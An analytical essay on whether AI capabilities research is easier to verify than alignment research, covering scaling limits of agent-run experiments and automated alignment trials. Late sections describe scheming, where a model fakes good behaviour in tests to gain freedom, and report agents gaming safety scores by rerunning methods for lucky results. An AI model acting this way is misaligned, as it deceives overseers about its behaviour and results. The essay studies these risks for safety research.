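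Davidson also objects to borrowing σ from the rest of the economy. An estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing would imply that, with compute held fixed, even unlimited researchers could make AI progress only about six times as fast. He finds any limit below tenfold implausible, because very capable researchers could choose better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small runs. Some improvements, such as better software around a finished model, might need no large training run. He still thinks compute could eventually become a hard limit. He tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that, despite such bottlenecks, better software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year.

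### AI agents that search on small models

AI agents now run many small experiments without a person choosing each one. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, released autoresearch, in which an agent edits a short training program, trains a small language model, checks the result and tries again. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11 per cent faster.

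*Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (gu-log, 2026) describes a search that used a 12-layer model and a check that used a 24-layer one. On the larger model, the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The check matters because 700 useless changes would produce about 35 passes by chance in a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate, so a count of 20 successes proves little by itself. The faster training shows that the 20 changes were useful as a set, but it doesn't show that each one was, and a model that trains in under two hours is still tiny.

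Karpathy expects the leading companies to use swarms of agents that tune small models and "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". This would be the same process of testing at successive scales, but starting with more ideas. Ideas from a small public contest can also reach large models. METR notes that Muon first appeared in the speedrun, and that developers later used it in Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

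AI agents had received credit for only four of the speedrun's 77 records by April 2026, each shared with a person. METR rated none of them as a deep idea, but says they don't look very different from recent human contributions. It also warns that the list of records leaves out failed attempts, and that changes that help a 124-million-parameter model may not help one with more than 100 billion parameters.

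Improvements that an agent finds in short training runs can disappear in longer ones, even when the model stays the same size. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) let agents improve a 50-million-parameter model using training runs of at most ten minutes. They then trained six winning programs and the original program from scratch for an hour. At least four of the six still led the original after 40 minutes, but all six finished behind it. The original ended at 0.9295 bits per byte, a form of loss for which lower is better, and the six ended at between 0.9365 and 0.9765.

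Intermediate results can be misleading, as they were for one program that an agent had optimized to learn from less text. After 30 minutes and 1.0 billion tokens, it had reached a level that took the original about 48 minutes and 1.77 billion tokens. It stayed ahead of the original until about minute 51. But its learning rate had fallen to 2 per cent of its starting value by minute 27, so it could improve little after that. In another program, the rate reached zero after about 24 minutes. The agents had fitted these learning-rate schedules to short runs, where lowering the rate early helps.

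The underlying ideas held up better than the finished programs. Chen and colleagues gave an agent a library of the discoveries and let it search again with one-hour runs. The resulting model reached 0.9112 bits per byte, against 0.9295 for the original program at the same size. Some of this gain may come from tuning for the longer run rather than from the library, because the baseline was the original program, not a one-hour search without the library.

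Longer tests also reduce the number of ideas a team can try on a fixed budget. With 20 GPU-hours, the same team could test 60 candidates for 20 minutes each or 12 for 100 minutes each. When the team looked for the smallest acceptable model, the short tests found the smallest one, while longer tests found larger models that predicted text better.

Agents don't necessarily recheck earlier decisions when the model they are working on grows. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one agent run about 100 experiments on image-recognition models over ten weeks. Some training choices that worked best at 5.8 million parameters were the worse option at 22 million. The agent retested them only after the researchers told it to retune the recipe for the new size. The evidence comes from one agent working on one unusual design, but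 the cause could easily recur. The agent built on each successful change, and nothing in the procedure required it to retest earlier ones.

Other results are more encouraging. In *AutoData* (2026), an agent spent a few hundred steps searching for ways to select pretraining text, using a small GPT-2 model to evaluate them. The methods it found beat those designed by people, and the advantage held at several other model sizes. *AutoLLMResearch* (2026) describes an agent trained to predict good settings for expensive runs from the results of cheap ones. Such training could raise x in Whitfill and Wu's model, but it requires results from expensive runs that someone has already paid for.

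Agents can also work directly on the model that a developer wants to improve, which avoids the problem of scale. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents post-trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, turning the pretrained model into a usable assistant, in 104 hours for about $12,000. It scored 48.2 on tests that the agents had not used during development, compared with 47.9 for Alibaba's own version. The cost was low because the work was limited to post-training a small model. A pretraining change for a frontier model would still need to be tested on the scaling ladder.

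A cheap measurement can stop being useful even without a change of scale. The agents in *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) post-trained a 30-billion-parameter model and used an inexpensive internal test to choose between versions. Internal scores kept improving, but the score on an external test stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. The system eventually began to look for changes that might lower the internal score and raise the external one. It could do this only because it had an external score to compare with, and that comparison is the expensive part of testing a frontier pretraining run.

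Cheaper searches could therefore increase the demand for large tests. If agents raise the number of candidates in the invented case from 1,000 to 10,000 but find no more real improvements, the first test passes 515 of them, and still only 16 are real. The cost of the second stage rises from about $8 million to $65 million.

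## Whether capabilities research is still easier to verify than alignment research

Several writers on AI safety think AI agents can find out which of their ideas work more easily in capabilities research than in alignment research, and worry that automation will therefore speed up capabilities first. The results on scaling complicate this argument, because a test that uses little compute shows only how a capabilities idea affects a small model.

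### The claimed advantage

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number-go-up" research, they check whether a precise measurement such as loss has improved. In normal science they ask looser questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed, but further experiments or mathematics constrain the answers. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, they can evaluate work only by thinking and arguing about it.

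Carlsmith writes that capabilities research "benefits a lot from quantitative metrics". Alignment research has some too, since a team can measure how often a model flatters its users and train it to do so less. He regards much of the rest of alignment research as normal science, but some of it is conceptual, such as working out how a future system might become dangerous or assembling the overall argument that a system is safe. He expects conceptual work to be the hardest to evaluate, because people have a poor record of settling conceptual questions.

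He does not draw a sharp line between capabilities and alignment research. Choosing and interpreting capabilities experiments takes judgement, and he counts that part as normal science too.

Evaluation matters for automating research because a developer can train an AI system directly on judgments of its work. Even without such training, the developer can use those judgments to see whether the system is improving and to adjust it.

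Others make similar claims. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) states that alignment research, unlike capabilities research, "often requires solving much 'fuzzier' problems". Charlie Griffin wrote *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* for colleagues on the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Team. He accepts that a capabilities idea is hard to judge in isolation, but says that "it eventually cashes out in improved performance on benchmarks". He thinks alignment may have no equivalent test that is safe to run.

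### The objection from scale

No one appears to have published the full objection to this claim, so what follows is a reconstruction:

- Cheap tests of a capabilities idea measure its benefit in small models.
- What matters is the benefit at frontier scale.
- Only a few companies can measure that.
- For everyone else, capabilities ideas are therefore hard to verify too.

The argument also depends on the unstated premise that benefits in small models are a poor guide to benefits in large ones. Otherwise, testing on small models would be enough.

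*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* comes closest to making this objection. It describes a hypothetical 2030 in which AI systems solve major alignment problems while capabilities still depend mostly on huge increases in compute, so automation helps capabilities research less. It also describes the opposite case, in which alignment falls behind because it needs new concepts and has fewer clear feedback signals. Both scenarios are illustrations rather than forecasts, and they concern the speed of research more than how to verify it.

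Results below frontier scale matter too. Someone building an 8-billion-parameter model needs to know what works at that size, and many organisations can afford to test it. But the worry about automation is mainly about the most capable systems, and for those the premise that only frontier scale matters is reasonable.

Small tests only partly predict whether a capability improvement will survive at larger scale. In the Tencent team's repeat of the Transformer test, 11 of the 12 changes tried at both sizes either helped at both or hurt at both, if a collapse counts as harm. Small tests can therefore often show whether a change helps or hurts, at least over a modest increase in size. They are much worse at ranking good changes, and they did not reveal the defect in MiniMax's hybrid.

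Even researchers at the richest companies seldom learn what effect a single change had at full scale, because these companies have little reason to train a second frontier model without the change as a baseline.

How much this matters depends on whether "hard to verify" means that a test is expensive, that its result comes late, or that people can reasonably disagree even after seeing the result.

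### Expensive tests

The objection is correct about cost. At the prices used earlier, comparing two frontier-scale models would cost about $2.6 billion. Someone who thinks capabilities research is easier to verify than alignment research can reply that an expensive test may still give a clear answer. The companies most likely to automate AI research also have the most money for tests.

This reply works for a company that wants to check a few important ideas. It works less well for training an AI system to do research, which may take thousands of verdicts. If a developer needed 10,000 verdicts and a new run for each, the runs would cost about $130 million in total if each used a hundred-thousandth of frontier compute, and about $130 billion if each used a hundredth.

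Even a very rich company would therefore have to train its system mainly on results from small models. The system could become good at finding changes that help small models but not large ones. The agents in *Auto-Research Arena* had a version of this problem, since the programs that won their short runs lost in longer ones.

The damage from such errors depends on whether they are random. If small tests give the right answer 80 per cent of the time and the mistakes have no pattern, a system can still learn from them, though it needs more examples. If the tests consistently favour ideas whose benefits fade with scale, more examples will only reinforce the mistake. For example, a short test will always favour a schedule that lowers the learning rate too early.

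A developer can reduce a consistent error in small tests by running some larger ones and measuring how far off the small ones were. This takes much less compute than testing every idea at full scale. It won't catch every reversal, but it helps capabilities researchers judge how much to trust their small tests.

### Late answers

An AI system that proposes hundreds of ideas a day can't wait months for each frontier-scale result, so the delay would slow automated research even with an unlimited budget.

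Griffin thinks infrequent feedback affects the two fields more equally than a lack of safe feedback does. Alignment tests can also be slow. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner note that some failures may appear only when AI agents work for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. They worry that alignment "may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to obtain".

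Rare failures in long tasks could be slow to detect. If a failure occurs in one of every 1,000 tasks, a team needs about 3,000 tasks for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If each task takes three days, that is 9,000 days of agent time. The team can run many agents at once, but showing that a new training method makes the failure rarer would take even more tasks.

Discovering late that a method fails can also have worse consequences in alignment research. When MiniMax gave up its hybrid, it lost time and compute but could carry on. Carlsmith points out that a capabilities team can usually try again after a failed training run, whereas a mistake in the argument that a powerful AI system is safe might cause irreversible harm.

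Griffin describes a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. To train an AI system to make money, a company could score it on a simulated trading account, then on a real one, then on the value of a whole company. Each test is more direct and riskier than the one before, but an irresponsible company could still get some feedback from the last one. The most direct test of whether a superintelligent system is aligned would be to deploy it and see whether it causes a catastrophe, but if it does, there may be no chance to use the result.

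### Answers that stay in dispute

Capabilities experiments don't always produce clear answers either. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards improve Qwen models and about which optimizer is best, and Tencent and ByteDance got opposite results with hyper-connections.

Griffin is right that capabilities research eventually produces a model that people can test, but a large training run combines many changes, and the test measures only their combined effect. Companies also rarely repeat their largest runs, so they don't know how much the result would vary by chance. A system that needs feedback on individual ideas would therefore learn much less from a frontier model's benchmark score than Griffin's argument implies.

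In most of these cases, though, researchers can describe an experiment that would largely settle the matter. They could run ByteDance's full version of hyper-connections in Tencent's code, or retrain a large model with one change removed. They don't because they lack the money, the access or the interest in repeating old work.

Many conceptual questions in alignment have no such experiment. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) calls them "fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that lack clear criteria for success and that people misjudge in systematic ways. It argues that an AI system could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments even without trying to deceive anyone. Having more people check the work would not help much if they all tended to make the same mistake.

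The paper also explains how correct individual results can lead to a wrong overall conclusion if researchers misjudge how the uncertainties in those results are related. Suppose a company runs five safety checks, each with a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If the checks are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. But suppose all five depend on one assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and all five fail if it is. The chance of missing the flaw is then at least 5 per cent, or 5,000 times as high.

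Capabilities researchers also have to combine uncertain results, but after a large run they learn whether the total improvement was smaller than expected, as in the earlier example of ten combined changes. Researchers assessing safety may not get a comparable measurement until the system is in use.

### Anthropic's production trial

Alignment researchers usually start with small models too, so they have their own version of the scaling problem. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents found a method that worked extremely well on a small model. Another of the agents' methods then made no clear difference in a production model.

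The experiment was about training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. This is a stand-in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. If the weak teacher scores w, the strong model scores s after learning from the teacher, and it would score c after learning from correct answers, the measure of success is

(s − w) / (c − w)

A result of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

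The strong model had about 4 billion parameters and the weak one half a billion. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and scored 0.23 on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after five more days, costing about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Another of their leading methods scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code.

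The team then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

The method starts by asking the strong model which of two replies it prefers. It uses the strength of these preferences to estimate where the weak teacher is wrong, corrects the teacher's labels, and trains the strong model on the corrected labels. On the production data, Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited the preferences poorly, because they had the model choose between A and B in a single token, without reasoning first.

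This is one failed attempt with one method, so it is weak evidence that alignment methods in general don't scale. The team changed the model, the data and the training software all at once, so the failure could be due to the change in implementation as much as the change in scale.

It is also unclear whether the trial used the agents' best method. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that scored 0.78 in the small-scale test, well below the best score of 0.97. A trial of the top-scoring method might have gone better.

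### Methods that worked on larger models

The August 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues had more encouraging results. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception, flattery and helping with harmful requests, in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

For each failure, the agents tried to improve a model's results on three to five benchmarks, while the researchers kept another benchmark hidden from them. The researchers then used the best methods to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In all ten cases, the chosen method still beat the untreated model on the hidden benchmark.

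The researchers had used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it wasn't a completely independent test. They also ran an audit called Petri, in which one AI model invents situations that might provoke the failure and another scores how badly the tested model behaves. The methods reduced the failure in almost every comparison, on both the original and the larger models. The Petri results are better evidence that the methods transfer, because the researchers hadn't used Petri to choose them.

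Enlarging a 7-billion-parameter model 4.7 times still gives only about 33 billion parameters, which is small beside a frontier model. The alignment methods have passed a scaling test similar to the ones that capabilities methods often pass before they run into trouble. MiniMax's hybrid, for example, looked good at 28 billion parameters.

Some of the safety gains may also have made the models worse at following instructions, though the tests were too imprecise to confirm this. The team measured instruction following, among other abilities, to check that the models hadn't become less useful. Scores fell for all ten methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A method failed the check only if the drop was clearly larger than noise, which at this sample size meant more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't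 show that ability is unchanged.

The agents also sometimes exploited noise in the safety scores. The team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had rerun the same method to try to get a better score by chance. None of these became a method that the team reported. But random seeds cause the same problem in capabilities research, and alignment benchmarks are no less prone to it.

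### Testing alignment methods directly on a large model

Chen and colleagues also had an agent work on a much more capable model from the start. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 was the slightly weaker model, scoring 156 against 158 on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

The agent tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. According to Anthropic, the best set contained about 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap between the early version's Petri score and a perfect score. The released version of Opus 4.8 reached 72 per cent.

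Petri was no longer an independent test here because the agent was optimising for its score. An agent that tries 50 solutions and keeps the one with the best audit score will tend to find some that do better on the audit than in real use. The 65 per cent figure may therefore overstate how close the agent came to Anthropic's own training.

The agent developed its solution on the large model, so the experiment shows that researchers can sometimes avoid relying on transfer from small models. It doesn't show that methods transfer. Alignment training often happens after pretraining, so researchers can start from a finished large model and try many versions of that training. Testing a change to the network's design or the pretraining optimizer usually requires training a new model from scratch.

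Alignment research can therefore have an advantage in compute. Carlsmith also notes that empirical alignment experiments often need much less of it than capabilities experiments. But he adds that if ordinary pretraining produced models that secretly work against their developers, alignment researchers might have to compare different kinds of pretraining, which would also take a lot of compute.

Access is a separate obstacle. Anthropic can run experiments on an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, but a university can't. Outsiders can study large models whose parameters are public, as Chen and colleagues did with models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, but their findings may not apply to the most capable private models. The objection from scale was that everyone outside a few companies has trouble verifying capabilities ideas, and much the same is true of alignment ideas about frontier models.

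### Failures that small models do not show

A method can only reduce a failure that a model already has. When Chen and colleagues chose models for their experiment, they excluded any case in which the model scored below 0.05 or above 0.9 on a benchmark. A score near zero might mean the model lacked a necessary ability, and a score near the maximum left too little room to improve.

These limits make sense for comparing training methods, but they rule out studying failures that require more ability than a small model has. For example, researchers can't test whether a model would pursue a harmful long plan if the model can't carry out long plans. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures have no benchmark because they are new in frontier models or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure.

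Capabilities research has the same blind spot, since MiniMax's test models may have been too weak at mathematics to reveal the hybrid's defect.

Alignment research will also be harder to verify if models become able to recognise a test and behave differently during it. Researchers call it "scheming" when an AI system hides its aims from its developers while seeking power. Such a system might behave well in every small test to gain more freedom later.

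Carlsmith suggests training a model on easy problems, checking its behaviour on slightly harder ones, and using the results to predict what it will do on problems too hard for people to check. This is much like testing a new optimizer on a series of increasingly large models. But he notes that the method fails if the model deliberately misleads its developers about how it will behave on the problems they can't check.

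An optimizer that works well on small models may work badly on large ones, but it doesn't adapt to the test, so researchers can look for ordinary causes, such as a learning rate that doesn't suit a wider network. A model that adapts its behaviour to the test is harder to evaluate, because each improvement to the test may also change what the model does to pass it.

The August experiment gives no evidence of this kind of deception in the treated models. But good test results would be weaker evidence of safety if researchers had reason to think a model could fake them. Carlsmith therefore also wants ways to examine a model's internal workings and training, so that developers don't have to rely only on its answers.

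### The gap that remains

Scale also makes alignment research harder to verify, so the objection removes the verifiability advantage of capabilities research only if scale makes capabilities ideas harder to check by a larger amount. Scale does sometimes raise the cost of a decisive experiment more for capabilities research than for alignment research, but the evidence suggests that it makes agreement on the results harder to reach in alignment research.

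The difference between one research question and another is often larger than the difference between the two fields.

| Question | Cost and time of a direct test | What remains uncertain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Does a new activation function help a 1-billion-parameter model? | A few hundred dollars and less than a day per run | Chance variation and the choice of settings |
| Does the same change help at frontier scale? | About $1.3 billion and several months per run | Chance variation, and the effect of each change if the run combines several |
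| Does a training method reduce flattery in a small model? | About 30 minutes of training on one chip | Whether the benchmark reflects real use, and whether other abilities suffered |
| Will a superintelligent system remain aligned when people can no longer control it? | No safe direct test | Most of the question |

A researcher who wants quick, inexpensive feedback might reasonably prefer reducing flattery in models to improving frontier pretraining, which is an exception to the claim that capabilities research is easier to verify. The need for such feedback is also why Anthropic chose problems with clear scores for its automated researchers.

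But progress on measurable failures may not add up to a safe system, and this is harder to test than whether capability improvements work together. A company can combine many uncertain ideas for improving capabilities, train the model, and measure how capable it is. If the model is worse than expected, the company can usually go back. Researchers can't safely test a combination of uncertain alignment results the same way, because that would mean giving an untrustworthy system the power to cause a catastrophe.

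This argument is about which tests are possible. Nobody has measured how hard ideas are to verify across a representative sample from both fields, so there is no good estimate of the gap's size. The argument is also weaker for systems that can do only limited harm, because developers can release those, watch for failures and correct them.

Griffin identifies two disputed questions whose answers would affect the size of the gap. One is how much we can learn from experiments on current models about models more capable than people. The other is whether capabilities will grow gradually or in sudden jumps.

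If capabilities grow gradually, researchers might be able to test each new model using a slightly weaker one, as in the Opus 4.8 experiment. Each generation would then provide some evidence about whether the previous methods still worked. After a sudden jump, they would have to trust their methods on a system quite unlike any they had tested, and a mistake could be too serious to correct.
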